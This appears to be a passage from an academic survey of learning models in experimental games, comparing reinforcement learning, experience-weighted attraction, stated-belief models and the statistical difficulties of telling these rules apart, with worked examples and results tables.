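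For each game, Erev and Roth estimated a model's parameters from the other 11 games and used them to simulate play. They compared the simulated and actual shares of each action in successive blocks of rounds. The one-parameter model is the basic rule with equal starting propensities. Its parameter is the sum of those propensities, and a large sum makes early learning slow.

The one-parameter model's typical error was about 10 percentage points, whether Erev and Roth fitted it to all 12 games or predicted each game from a fit to the others. Equilibrium predictions, which have no parameters to fit, were off by about 19 points. Predictions improved further when Erev and Roth added forgetting and experimentation to the model, or when they used a form of stochastic fictitious play instead.

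Sarin and Vahid list the errors game by game, which shows where the advantage came from. The table gives typical errors in percentage points when each model uses the parameter values that best fit all 12 games together.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Five Suppes-Atkinson games | Other seven games | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement | 1 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| With forgetting and experimentation | 3 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
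| Stochastic fictitious play | 4 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| Sarin and Vahid's rule | 1 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 26.5 | 10.6 | 18.9 |

Equilibrium did badly overall because of the five Suppes-Atkinson games, in four of which the players earned no money. In six of the other seven games, equilibrium came closer to the data than the basic rule. The difference was largest in O'Neill's card game, where equilibrium missed by 3.7 points and the basic rule by 13.5. The three-parameter model came closer to the data than equilibrium in five of the seven, but its parameters were fitted to these same games.

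The overall ranking depends heavily on which games earlier experimenters happened to choose. Erev, Roth and others later drew games at random to avoid this problem.

The small gap in accuracy between reinforcement and stochastic fictitious play is also hard to interpret. In one of the Suppes-Atkinson games, the players did not know the payoff table, so they could not have calculated the expected payoffs that fictitious play requires. Stochastic fictitious play still missed their choices by only 4.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the three-parameter reinforcement model. A model can evidently match average choices closely without describing how people arrived at them.

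### A deterministic rule without beliefs about opponents

Sarin and Vahid thought economists could keep the assumption that people maximise something. Their players carry a single number for each action, an assessment of what it will pay, and always choose the action with the highest assessment. After receiving a payoff x from that action, a player updates its assessment u to

$$u_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,u_t + \eta\,x_t ,$$

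where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The other assessments stay as they were.

Suppose Row starts the colour game with assessments of 5 for Green and 4.9 for Red, plays Green and earns 3. With η = 0.1, Green's assessment drops to 4.8 and Row switches to Red. With η = 0.01, it drops only to 4.98, and Row would switch only after six consecutive payoffs of 3.

The starting assessments and the payoffs received fully determine a player's choices. Sarin and Vahid drew the starting assessments at random between the lowest and highest possible payoffs, so simulated players differed. On the same 12 games, with one η for all, the rule did slightly better than basic reinforcement, as the table shows. When they predicted each game from the other 11, the two rules' mean squared errors were nearly equal, at 0.0101 and 0.0102.

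A deterministic rule can predict average choices as well as a probabilistic one, at least if players start with different assessments. Predicting averages is much easier than predicting each player's next choice.

The best-fitting learning rate, η, also varied widely between games. It was 0.010 for all the games together, but 0.004 in two of the Suppes-Atkinson games and 0.979 in O'Neill's, where the best-fitting player judged a card almost entirely by what it had paid the last time. If η described a stable habit of mind, it should not have varied this much. Sarin and Vahid's good result with one shared value depended partly on averaging over games whose best-fitting values were very different.

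Sarin and Vahid had their own doubts about scoring models on blocks of rounds, because dividing the same session into fewer blocks can reverse the ranking of two models. For two experiments, they also compared the whole group's predicted and actual choices in every round. The next table shows the number of rounds in which the two differed significantly at the 5 per cent level. The learning rules use the parameter values fitted to all 12 games.

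| Model | O'Neill, Row | O'Neill, Column | New experiment, Row | New experiment, Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement | 30 | 10 | 52 | 46 |
| Sarin and Vahid's rule | 32 | 10 | 42 | 48 |
| Equilibrium | 9 | 1 | 153 | 219 |
| Rounds tested | 105 | 105 | 500 | 500 |

A perfect model would fail in about 5 per cent of rounds by chance, or about 5 rounds in O'Neill's experiment and 25 in the new one. Equilibrium was clearly the best of the three models in O'Neill's experiment and by far the worst in the new one. The two learning rules failed at similar rates in both, so the results did not settle whether random or deterministic reinforcement was the better model. With only 25 pairs of players in O'Neill's experiment and 9 in the new one, the tests could miss sizeable errors. They also concern the group's choices in each round, and do not show whether either rule can predict one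 person's next choice.

### What the players could see

Reinforcement is most plausible when players see little besides their own payoffs. Andreas Blume and his co-authors compared it with belief learning in sender-receiver games, in which a player with private information sends a message to another, who then chooses an action. When players saw no history of play, reinforcement fitted their choices far better. When they did see it, both kinds of model fitted games in which sender and receiver wanted the same outcome. One would expect these results if people form beliefs when they have something to base them on. But the second result does not show which method players used, because in a common-interest game the messages and actions that have earned high payoffs also tend to be the best responses.

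Other experiments show that extra information changes how quickly people learn. In the best-shot game, play moved towards equilibrium faster when both players knew they had the same payoffs. The basic rule uses only a player's own payoffs, so it can explain the difference only through different first choices. Duffy and Hopkins found a larger effect in market entry games, in which people simultaneously decide whether to enter a market that pays less as more of them enter. Players with minimal information began to approach equilibrium only after close to 100 rounds, while those who saw what each opponent had done learned the equilibrium relatively quickly. According to Duffy and Hopkins, existing learning models predicted no effect from this information, so the result is as much a problem for belief learning models as for reinforcement learning models.

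A more fundamental objection is that these rules ignore what the other actions would have earned, which people often learn. In the second round of the example, Row earned 3 by playing Red against Green, but would have earned 6 by playing Green. The basic rule adds 3 to the propensity for Red and nothing to the propensity for Green. Subtracting the minimum payoff removes the reward for Red, but still adds nothing to the propensity for Green.

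People who see these foregone payoffs appear to use them. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) estimated that foregone payoffs carried about half as much weight as payoffs received. *Interactive Learning and Generalization in Repeated Games* (Marchiori, 2010) compared learning models on 35 data sets in which players knew the payoff table and saw their opponents' choices. The two most accurate models both relied on regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best action would have earned. In one of them, a player shifts towards the action that would have been best, and shifts further when the regret is greater. In this model, Row would shift towards Green after the second round of the example.

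Erev and Roth (2007) reviewed experiments in which individuals chose without an opponent, and wrote that learning models without foresight fit well when the environment is static and people see both the payoffs they obtained and those they gave up. Such models need no beliefs about opponents, since a player can add up what each action would have earned without forecasting anything. In the colour game, Green would have earned 24 over the five rounds and Red 19, or 4.8 and 3.8 per round, which are exactly the expected payoffs under fictitious play. When players give foregone payoffs full weight, their choices alone cannot show whether they hold beliefs about their opponents or only track the payoffs of their own actions.

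## Experience-weighted attraction, 1999 to 2007

Fictitious play in effect gives foregone payoffs full weight, and Roth and Erev's basic rule gives them none. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho instead estimated the weight from data in their model, experience-weighted attraction (EWA), which they presented in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*.

### The equations

Each action a has an attraction A, a running score. The model also keeps an experience weight N, a count of past rounds in which older rounds may count for less. After each round, both change as follows:

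$$N_t = \rho N_{t-1} + 1,$$

$$A_t(a) = \frac{\varphi N_{t-1} A_{t-1}(a) + \left[\delta + (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{1}[a_t=a]\right]\pi(a,s_t)}{N_t}.$$

The term in square brackets equals one for the action the player used and δ for every other action. The logit rule then gives the choice probabilities, using attractions in place of expected payoffs.

The parameter φ sets how much of the old attraction carries over from one round to the next. It may be below one because people forget, or because they deliberately discard old information when they think their opponents are changing.

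The parameter ρ determines whether attractions behave like totals or averages. Suppose one action would earn a point more than another in every round, with δ and φ both equal to one and no experience before the first round. If ρ = 0, N is always one and the gap between the attractions reaches 20 points after 20 rounds. If ρ = 1, the attractions are averages and the gap stays at one point. At λ = 0.2, the better action then has probability 0.98 with ρ = 0 and 0.55 with ρ = 1, so a low ρ lets players lock in to an action that has done well.

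The initial attractions represent players' leanings before the first round, and the initial N sets how many rounds of experience those leanings count as.

### Two older models as special cases

To get reinforcement learning, set δ = 0, ρ = 0 and the initial N to one. N then stays at one, and the second equation becomes

$$A_t(a) = \varphi A_{t-1}(a) + \mathbf{1}[a_t=a]\,\pi(a,s_t).$$

This is Roth and Erev's running total, with a share 1 − φ forgotten each round. The remaining difference is that Roth and Erev made choice probabilities proportional to the totals instead of using the logit rule.

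To get weighted fictitious play, set δ = 1 and ρ = φ:

$$A_t(a) = \frac{\varphi N_{t-1}A_{t-1}(a) + \pi(a,s_t)}{\varphi N_{t-1}+1}.$$

Beliefs in weighted fictitious play with γ = φ follow an equation of the same form:

$$b_{t+1}(s) = \frac{\varphi N_{t-1}b_t(s) + \mathbf{1}[s_t=s]}{\varphi N_{t-1}+1}.$$

Multiplying both sides by π(a, s) and summing over the opponent's actions s gives the equation for the attraction, with the expected payoff of a in place of A. So if attractions equal expected payoffs before the first round, they equal them in every later round. Setting φ = 0 gives Cournot beliefs and setting φ = 1 gives fictitious-play beliefs, both with logit choices.

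### The colour game again

Take the same five rounds as before, with δ = 0.5, φ = 0.9, ρ = 0 and initial attractions of zero.

| Round | Column plays | Row plays | Added to Green | Added to Red | Attraction of Green | Attraction of Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Green | 6 | 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Green | Red | 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 4.35 |
| 3 | Red | Red | 1.5 | 5 | 9.06 | 8.92 |
| 4 | Green | Green | 6 | 1.5 | 14.15 | 9.52 |
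| 5 | Red | Green | 3 | 2.5 | 15.74 | 11.07 |

In round 2, Row earned 3 from Red and would have earned 6 from Green, so both colours gain 3. At λ = 0.2, the final gap of 4.67 means that Row chooses Green in round 6 with probability 0.72.

The next table shows the probability of Green in round 6 as δ and Row's own record vary, while Column's choices stay the same.

| δ | Row played Green, Red, Red, Green, Green | Row played Red four times, then Green |
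|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The lower δ is, the more Row's own past choices matter. Researchers can therefore estimate δ by comparing players who faced the same opposing choices but chose differently themselves, and measuring how much their later choices differ.

The level of payoffs also affects the predictions when δ is below one. Like Erev and Roth, Camerer and Ho subtracted the lowest possible payoff from every payoff. Doing so here would lower the probability of Green from 0.72 to 0.65 with δ = 0.5, but the probability would stay at 0.66 with δ = 1.

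### The 1999 estimates

Camerer and Ho tested the model on Mookherjee and Sopher's zero-sum games, the median game of Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, and a guessing game often called the beauty contest. In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to the player closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of each data set and used them to predict the rest.

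Estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, φ was between about 0.8 and 1, and ρ ranged from 0 to φ. EWA generally outperformed both of its special cases, although belief models did better in some of the zero-sum games. Because EWA contains weighted fictitious play, a belief model can do better only on new data or after a penalty for extra parameters.

The working-paper version of *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* also reports that reinforcement models often fitted the estimation data better than belief models but predicted the held-out data worse. Mookherjee and Sopher favored models based on payoffs received because of their fit within the sample, so this reversal is a reason to trust that conclusion less.

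### Too many parameters

Critics objected that EWA had too many parameters, and larger games add more because every action has its own initial attraction. The best-fitting values also change from game to game. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong plotted estimates from 20 data sets. The estimates for many of the games with mixed-strategy equilibria clustered near reinforcement with averaged payoffs and a low δ, but the other estimates were scattered widely. A forecaster would therefore not know which values to use for a new game.

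In *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, Ho, Camerer and Chong (2007) replied with a version that has one free parameter, λ. They fixed some of the other parameters and replaced φ and δ with functions of what the player has seen.

The function for φ detects changes in the opponent's behaviour. Let h(s) be the share of all rounds so far in which the opponent used action s, and let r(s) be the share in the recent past. In a game with a pure-strategy equilibrium, the recent past is just the last round. Then

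$$\varphi_t = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s \left[h_t(s)-r_t(s)\right]^2 .$$

If an opponent has always done the same thing, the sum is zero and φ is one, so the player keeps all past experience. If the opponent repeats one action for nine rounds and switches in the tenth, the sum is 0.9² + 0.9² and φ drops to 0.19. A switch in the second round lowers φ only to 0.75, because the opponent had barely established a pattern.

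In games where the only equilibria are mixed, opponents should vary their choices, so the recent past covers as many rounds as there are actions in the mixture. In the colour game, that is two rounds. Column's last two choices were Green and Red, so the recent share of Green is 0.5, compared with 0.6 overall, and φ is 0.99. Camerer and colleagues also blended in a starting value of 0.5 with weight 1/t, which lowers φ to 0.89 after five rounds.

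The function for δ sets how much weight players give to foregone payoffs. In the 2007 model, a foregone payoff counts in full if it is at least as high as the payoff received, and not at all if it is lower. Row would therefore ignore Red's 3 after earning 6 from Green in round 1, but count Green's 6 in full after earning 3 from Red in round 2. Once play reaches a pure-strategy equilibrium, no other action would have paid more, so players reinforce only what they are already doing. Ho and colleagues describe this as a shift from weighted fictitious play towards reinforcement as play settles. An earlier version set δ to φ divided by the number of actions in the equilibrium mixture, which gives slightly less than one half in the colour game.

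### Predictions for seven games

Camerer and colleagues tested this earlier version on seven games. They estimated each model on 70 per cent of the subjects and predicted the choices of the rest. In most of the models, they used first-round choices to set the initial attractions, which left five parameters for EWA and two each for weighted fictitious play and a reinforcement model that accounts for how much payoffs vary. The table gives log-likelihoods for the held-out subjects.

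| Game | Choices | Self-tuning EWA | EWA | Weighted fictitious play | Reinforcement | Quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental divide | 315 | −470 | −460 | −565 | −557 | −806 |
| Median game | 160 | −104 | −83 | −95 | −105 | −285 |
| Guessing game | 580 | −2,119 | −2,042 | −2,051 | −2,504 | −2,497 |
| Price matching | 160 | −445 | −443 | −465 | −561 | −720 |
| Zero-sum games | 960 | −1,382 | −1,387 | −1,405 | −1,392 | −1,400 |
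| Patent race | 1,760 | −1,897 | −1,878 | −2,279 | −1,864 | −2,914 |
| Entry into two markets | 739 | −436 | −437 | −471 | −429 | −509 |
| All games, shared parameters | 4,674 | −6,852 | −7,100 | −7,935 | −9,128 | −9,037 |

EWA scores best in four games and close to the best in the other three. Weighted fictitious play doesn't score best in any game, though it is nearly as good as EWA in the guessing game.

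The models perform almost the same on the zero-sum games. Choosing at random would score about −1,525. The best learning model scores only 18 points better than quantal response equilibrium, a static forecast, and weighted fictitious play scores slightly worse than that forecast. The disagreements about which learning rule best fits Mookherjee and Sopher's students are therefore over very small differences.

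Self-tuning EWA is clearly ahead in the last row, but the comparison favours it because Camerer and colleagues made the games share every parameter except λ. Self-tuning EWA has no other parameter, so sharing did not affect its fit, whereas EWA's total fell from −6,730 to −7,100. The result still shows that the two functions track differences between games better than one fixed set of EWA parameters. With enough data to fit EWA separately to each game, EWA would predict better than self-tuning EWA by about 120 points in total, mostly because of the guessing game.

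The researchers might also have shaped the functions to suit these seven games. To check, they announced at conferences in 2001 that they would analyse any data people sent them by the end of the year. They received three data sets, and the chapter reports on the first, another guessing game with 80 held-out choices. Self-tuning EWA scored −309, worse than the −279 of both EWA and weighted fictitious play but better than reinforcement at −344. *Functional EWA*, by Camerer, Ho and Chong, added three games to the original seven, and one of the two versions of EWA still generally predicted best. Ho and colleagues concluded in 2007 that the self-tuning model predicts behaviour in new games as well as EWA does, and reliably better than quantal response equilibrium.

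### Where foregone payoffs should count for less

The guessing game is one of three games that show why an intermediate weight helps. Most players win nothing in any given round, so a reinforcement rule gives them almost no reason to change their number. But a player who notices that a lower number would have won has a reason to move down. Subjects did move down quickly, and by the fifth round half of them chose numbers from 1 to 10. Even EWA predicted a slower fall than this, and Camerer and colleagues later added players who foresee that others are learning.

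Price matching shows the opposite problem. Two players each name a price from 80 to 200, and both receive the lower price. In one version, the player with the lower price also gains 50 and the other loses 50. A player who names 80 when the opponent names 90 earns 130 but would have earned 139 by naming 89. Belief learning therefore favours prices just above 80 and predicted too many choices between 81 and 90 in the later rounds, when many subjects named exactly 80. Experience-weighted attraction, as estimated for this game, weights the forgone 139 at only 63 per cent, or about 88, so 80 gains more strength than 89.

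In the continental divide game, seven players choose numbers from 1 to 14, and each player's payoff depends on their own number and the group's median. The game has one equilibrium at 3, which pays 60 cents, and another at 12, which pays 112 cents. The five groups that started with a median below 7 ended near 3, and the five that started above 7 ended near 12. Choices clustered more tightly around 12 than around 3.

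Belief learning with logit choices cannot produce that difference, because missing the equilibrium number by one costs 2 cents at both equilibria. Under EWA with δ = 0.5, a player who chooses 12 when the median is 12 adds 112 to the attraction of 12 and 55 to that of 11, a gap of 57. At the lower equilibrium, the gap is 31. Subtracting the lowest payoff in the table changes the gaps to about 166 and 140, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction.

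### What a model's advice is worth

Camerer and Ho proposed measuring a model's economic value because log-likelihoods do not show whether a gain in accuracy matters to players. Economic value is how much more subjects would have earned by best-responding to the model's forecasts of the other players' choices. To calculate it, the researchers find the best response to the forecast in each round, work out what it would have earned against the others' actual choices, and subtract what the subject earned.

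Camerer and colleagues estimated each model on six games and used it to give advice in the seventh. The following table shows the percentage changes in subjects' earnings, with the games ordered by how much self-tuning EWA's advice helped, from least to most.

| Game | Self-tuning EWA | EWA | Weighted fictitious play | Reinforcement | Quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into two markets | −2.7 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −1.9 | 9.9 |
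| Median game | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| Patent race | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Continental divide | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | −9.4 | −30.4 |
| Zero-sum games | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 5.8 | −1.8 |
| Price matching | 10.3 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Guessing game | 49.9 | 40.8 | 26.7 | −7.2 | −63.5 |

If the subjects had been in equilibrium, no advice could have raised their earnings on average. The positive figures therefore show that people missed profitable best responses to behaviour that a simple model could forecast. Most of the gains are modest, partly because in some games even perfect foresight would have added little. The gain was 50 per cent in the guessing game, but only the winner of that game is paid, so a few extra wins raise earnings by a large percentage. In a group of seven, for example, a player would gain that much by winning about 21 per cent of rounds instead of 14.

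In the entry game, quantal response equilibrium had the worst log-likelihood but gave by far the best advice. Advice depends only on which action the forecast makes most profitable, so a model can get the probabilities badly wrong and still recommend the right action.

The calculation also holds the other players' choices fixed, although a different choice by one subject might have changed what opponents did next. Camerer and colleagues thought this effect was small in most games. Ho, Camerer and Chong adjusted for it in *The Economics of Learning Models* and still found that self-tuning EWA added the most value.

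### Interpreting a δ of one half

The most natural reading of δ = 0.5 is that each player gives foregone payoffs half the weight of received ones. Camerer and colleagues suggest a psychological basis for this: a fast, automatic process reinforces the choice the player made, while a slower one evaluates whether another choice would have been better. But they inferred δ from choices, and other kinds of player would make similar choices.

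Suppose half the Row players have δ = 0 and the other half have δ = 1. After the five rounds in the example, 71 per cent of them should play Green on average, compared with 72 per cent if everyone has δ = 0.5. For players who chose Red four times and then Green, the figures are 41 and 39 per cent. A researcher could hardly tell the two populations apart from group averages, even though nobody in the mixed one gives foregone payoffs half weight.

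The same players could also change the weight they give to forgone payoffs, δ, from round to round, as in the 2007 attention function. A player who gives full weight to better alternatives and none to worse ones would choose Green with probability 0.75 after the first history and 0.54 after the second. A player with a constant δ of 0.5 would choose it with probability 0.72 and 0.39, so only the second history would help a researcher tell the two kinds of player apart.

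Differences between players can also bias the estimate of δ. Camerer and colleagues cite work by Nathaniel Wilcox showing that when players differ in all their parameters, estimating a single δ for everyone gives too low a value in games with mixed-strategy equilibria. They accept that this may explain why low values so often fit those games.

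## Stated beliefs and the limits of model comparison, 2000 to 2009

Reinforcement models need only players' choices and payoffs, which experimenters can observe. Belief models also need each player's forecast of what the opponent will do, and researchers usually calculated that forecast from the opponent's past choices. If a belief model predicted badly, players might not be acting on beliefs, or the formula might have estimated their beliefs incorrectly. Nyarko and Schotter thought this had made earlier comparisons unfair to belief learning, so they asked players what they expected their opponents to do.

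### Paying for honest forecasts

Before each of the 60 rounds of the colour game, students wrote down the chances that their opponent would play Green and Red. Nyarko and Schotter paid them for accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule. If r is the stated probability of Green, the student earned

$$2-2(1-r)^2 \ \text{ points if the opponent played Green,} \qquad 2-2r^2 \ \text{ points if Red.}$$

A forecast of 0.9 therefore earned 1.98 points if the opponent played Green and 0.38 if the opponent played Red. A student could earn at most 2 points, or 10 cents, from one forecast.

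Suppose the student really thinks that the probability of Green is q. The expected number of points is then

$$2-2q(1-q)-2(r-q)^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on the stated forecast, and it is zero when r equals q, so an honest forecast earns the most on average. But the incentive is weak. A student who believes the probability is 0.5 and writes 0.7 loses 0.08 points on average, or less than half a cent. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, also point out that the rule reliably encourages honesty only in people who do not mind risk. A cautious student could write 0.5 and earn 1.5 points for certain, although attitudes to risk probably matter little when only 10 cents are at stake.

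### Stated beliefs as predictors

Nyarko and Schotter put the stated beliefs into a logit rule and compared its predictions with those of four models that use only the history of play. The table shows the mean squared deviations for choices and for changes in choice from one round to the next.

| Model | Fixed opponent, choices | Fixed opponent, changes | Random opponents, choices | Random opponents, changes |
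|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Fictitious play | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| EWA | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

With fixed opponents, the stated-belief model beat EWA on both measures for 22 of the 28 students. Nyarko and Schotter report that it beat reinforcement on both measures for 20, but in their table of individual scores it is ahead for all 28. With random matching, the counts were 17 against EWA and 23 against reinforcement.

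When the students had a fixed opponent, they switched colour in about half of all rounds, and their stated beliefs also swung sharply. The other models' predictions mostly stayed nearly constant, in the middle of these choices. Fictitious play's predictions can hardly change late in a session, because after 30 rounds one more choice by the opponent moves the belief by at most about three percentage points.

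One student switched colour in more than nine rounds out of ten. The score for changes was about 0.93 for EWA, fictitious play and reinforcement, and 0.06 for stated beliefs. But weighted fictitious play scored 0.13 when γ was fitted to this student and could take any value. A formula based on past choices can therefore produce large swings, at least for some players.

The stated-belief model also predicted some students' choices much better than others'. Among students with fixed opponents, its score was below 0.06, close to perfect, for seven. For five others, whose choices had little to do with the beliefs they wrote down, its score was above 0.22, hardly better than forecasting one half every time.

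The stated-belief model has an advantage unrelated to learning, because it uses the belief a student wrote down just before choosing, while the other models have to forecast the choice from earlier rounds. The result is good evidence that most of these students' choices were consistent with their beliefs, but a researcher still can't use the model to predict the next round without first asking students what they believe. Nyarko and Schotter accepted this and concluded that economists needed a better model of how people form beliefs.

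The choice may also partly shape the stated beliefs. A student who has already settled on Green could write down a forecast that makes Green look sensible. Rutström and Wilcox cite work by Palfrey and Wang suggesting that stated beliefs are not always independent of the choices they are supposed to explain.

### Whether asking for beliefs changes play

Someone who has to write down a forecast before every choice may start to think more about the opponent. Nyarko and Schotter checked for this with 26 students who played fixed opponents without stating beliefs, and they found no clear difference in how well the history-based models fitted. Rutström and Wilcox looked for an effect in a game with more lopsided payoffs:

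| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 19, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A unit was worth 20 cents, so Row could win $3.80 with Up but only 20 cents with Down. In equilibrium, Column plays Left 5 per cent of the time and Row plays each action half the time.

In Rutström and Wilcox's experiment, fixed pairs played 36 rounds. Players in 40 pairs stated no beliefs, those in 46 pairs guessed their opponent's next choice without payment, and those in another 46 gave probabilities under a quadratic scoring rule. Rutström and Wilcox used simulations to help choose the payoffs, the number of rounds and the number of pairs, so that they would have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference between a belief learner and a reinforcement learner.

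Asking for beliefs changed how people played, but only among Row players. When Row players had stated their beliefs, belief-learning models fitted their choices better, and the initial beliefs those models implied were stronger and more realistic. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the large prize attracts Row players to Up more or less automatically, and that having to think about Column weakens the attraction. Neither Column players nor Nyarko and Schotter's students had such a prize, which may be why asking made no noticeable difference to them.

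Rutström and Wilcox also found that beliefs inferred from past play could predict choices better than stated beliefs did, the opposite of Nyarko and Schotter's result. Their formula for inferred beliefs was more flexible than weighted fictitious play because it could combine the overall record of the opponent's play with separate records of what the opponent had done after each of the four possible outcomes. For instance, if Column usually plays Right after losing to Up, Row's expectation of Right can jump as soon as Column loses to Up, even if Row has a long memory.

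In their view, a stated belief is itself only an estimate. People may lean towards an action without being aware of any forecast, and then have to work out what they believe when an experimenter asks.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had subjects play 14 different games with three actions per player and state their beliefs about their opponents. The subjects failed to choose a best response to their own stated beliefs almost half the time, whereas random choice would fail about two thirds of the time. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing. This makes it hard to treat a stated belief as the belief behind a choice. The mismatch may be smaller after 60 rounds of the same game, since these subjects played each game once and got no feedback.

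### Recovering a known rule

Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested four methods that economists were using to identify learning rules in matrix games, without needing to know what real people believe. He simulated experiments with artificial players whose rule he had programmed, fitted each method to their choices, and checked whether it identified that rule. All four had difficulty. Shachat and Swarthout (2002), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, describe the error rates as "exceedingly high", both for rejecting the true rule and for accepting a false one.

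A calculation for the colour game shows why this is hard. In the earlier example of Column's five choices, the logit rule gave Row's Green a probability of 0.64 with γ = 0.8 and 0.73 with γ = 1. Suppose the two rules stay this far apart for 60 rounds and the player's true γ is 0.8. The true rule's log-likelihood will then be only 1.3 higher on average, and the false rule will score higher in about one session in five. If the alternative were γ = 0 instead of 1, the forecasts would differ far more and the data would separate the rules easily. The reliability of a comparison therefore depends heavily on which rules are compared.

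Estimating the parameters of a single model raises similar problems. In *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000) simulated groups of 14 EWA players in two games with two actions each. They fixed ρ and the initial experience weight, which they could not estimate with reasonable precision, and tried to recover φ, δ and λ separately for each player. The table shows the average maximum-likelihood estimates for one player in a coordination game.

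| | True value | Average estimate, 30 rounds | Average estimate, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ (old attraction carried over) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| δ (weight on foregone payoffs) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| λ (precision) | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

These averages leave out the simulations in which the computer found no best estimate. With 30 rounds, that happened in 65 of 200 simulations for this player and in up to 131 for others. Sessions of 50 or 100 rounds did not help much, and the estimates began to look reasonable only at around 500 rounds, several times the length of most experiments.

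Short records often contain too little variation to estimate λ well. A player who picks the better of two actions with probability 0.95 will pick it in all 30 rounds of about one session in five. Any large λ fits such a record well, and the best-fitting value is infinite. This is partly why estimates of λ are too high on average.

In a coordination game, players with perfect memory (φ = 1) can get stuck in one equilibrium, after which more rounds provide almost no new information about their parameters. The researcher then needs more groups instead of longer sessions. Cabrales and García-Fontes simulated ten sessions of 30 rounds in which one parameter varied between players, and estimated its distribution instead of each player's value. The bias almost disappeared, but the estimates were still imprecise, and the method needs a correct assumption about the shape of the distribution.

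### Why reinforcement and belief learning can look alike

Better statistics cannot separate two rules that predict the same behaviour. Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, showed that reinforcement learning and stochastic fictitious play are much more similar than their assumptions suggest. Let p be the probability that Row plays Green, and let u_G and u_R be Row's expected payoffs from Green and Red, given Column's current choice probabilities.

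Under the basic Roth-Erev rule, let Q be the sum of Row's propensities. When Row plays Green, which happens with probability p, the payoff raises p by about (1 − p)u_G/Q. When Row plays Red, p falls by about p·u_R/Q. The average change is therefore

$$\frac{1}{Q}\,p(1-p)(u_G-u_R).$$

Biologists use the same expression, the replicator dynamic, for the growth of a type of animal that reproduces faster than its rivals.

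Under stochastic fictitious play, p depends on the average payoff difference over the past, d. The logit rule gives d = ln[p/(1 − p)]/λ. After t rounds, a new round moves d by (u_G − u_R − d)/(t + 1) on average, and a small change in d moves p by λp(1 − p) times as much. The average change in p is then about

$$\frac{\lambda}{t+1}\,p(1-p)\left[(u_G-u_R)-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

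The first term in the brackets gives the replicator dynamic again, and the second pushes p back towards one half. Experimentation has a similar effect in the reinforcement model, because part of each payoff goes to the colour that Row did not play. Hopkins proved that with experimentation, both models follow a replicator dynamic with a disturbance of this kind, so in many cases they lead to the same long-run play.

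The main difference he identified is that stochastic fictitious play learns faster. In the colour game, for example, Row earns about 4.2 points per round near equilibrium, so Q grows by about 4.2 per round and the steps shrink roughly as 1/(4.2t). With λ = 1, the steps under stochastic fictitious play are about four times as large. But researchers usually estimate λ and the starting propensities from the data, which can hide part of the difference in speed.

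Hopkins's result concerns average movements, which helps explain why both models predicted choice frequencies about equally well in Erev and Roth's twelve games. The models can still differ in their forecasts for a single player in a single round, because only the reinforcement forecast depends on the player's own past choices. Researchers can therefore use individual records to distinguish the models when averages cannot, provided that they allow for differences between players.

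### Pooling players who differ

Many researchers fitted one set of parameters to all players. Cheung and Friedman had already shown that players differ in memory and that ignoring this makes belief models fit worse. In *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, Wilcox (2006) found that ignoring differences between players also distorts comparisons between models, usually in favour of reinforcement models.

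Suppose that Column has played Green 60 per cent of the time over a long record, which makes Green worth one point more than Red to Row. All the Row players are belief learners who pay no attention to which colour earned them money. Half have λ = 0.2 and play Green with probability 0.55, and half have λ = 3 and play it with probability 0.95.

A researcher who assumes the same λ for everyone will forecast Green with probability 0.75 in every round. But a player who has just played Green is more likely to be one of the precise players, and so will play Green again with probability 0.81. After Red, the probability of Green is 0.59. A player's last choice therefore helps predict the next one, just as it would if people repeated actions that had paid off. The table shows the expected log-likelihood of each model.

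| Model | Expected log-likelihood per choice |
|---|---|
| Belief learning, one λ for everyone | −0.561 |
| Forecast based on the player's own last choice | −0.539 |
| Belief learning, each player's own λ | −0.440 |

With 28 players and 60 rounds, the second model would fit better than the first by about 36 units of log-likelihood, even though it misrepresents every player. Reinforcement models can benefit from this pattern because they use a player's own choices, but a belief model with a single λ cannot. The pattern also biases EWA when a researcher fits it to the whole group, pushing the estimate of δ below one even though every player gives foregone payoffs full weight. Wilcox found the bias both in comparisons of fit and in comparisons based on the parameters of a combined model.

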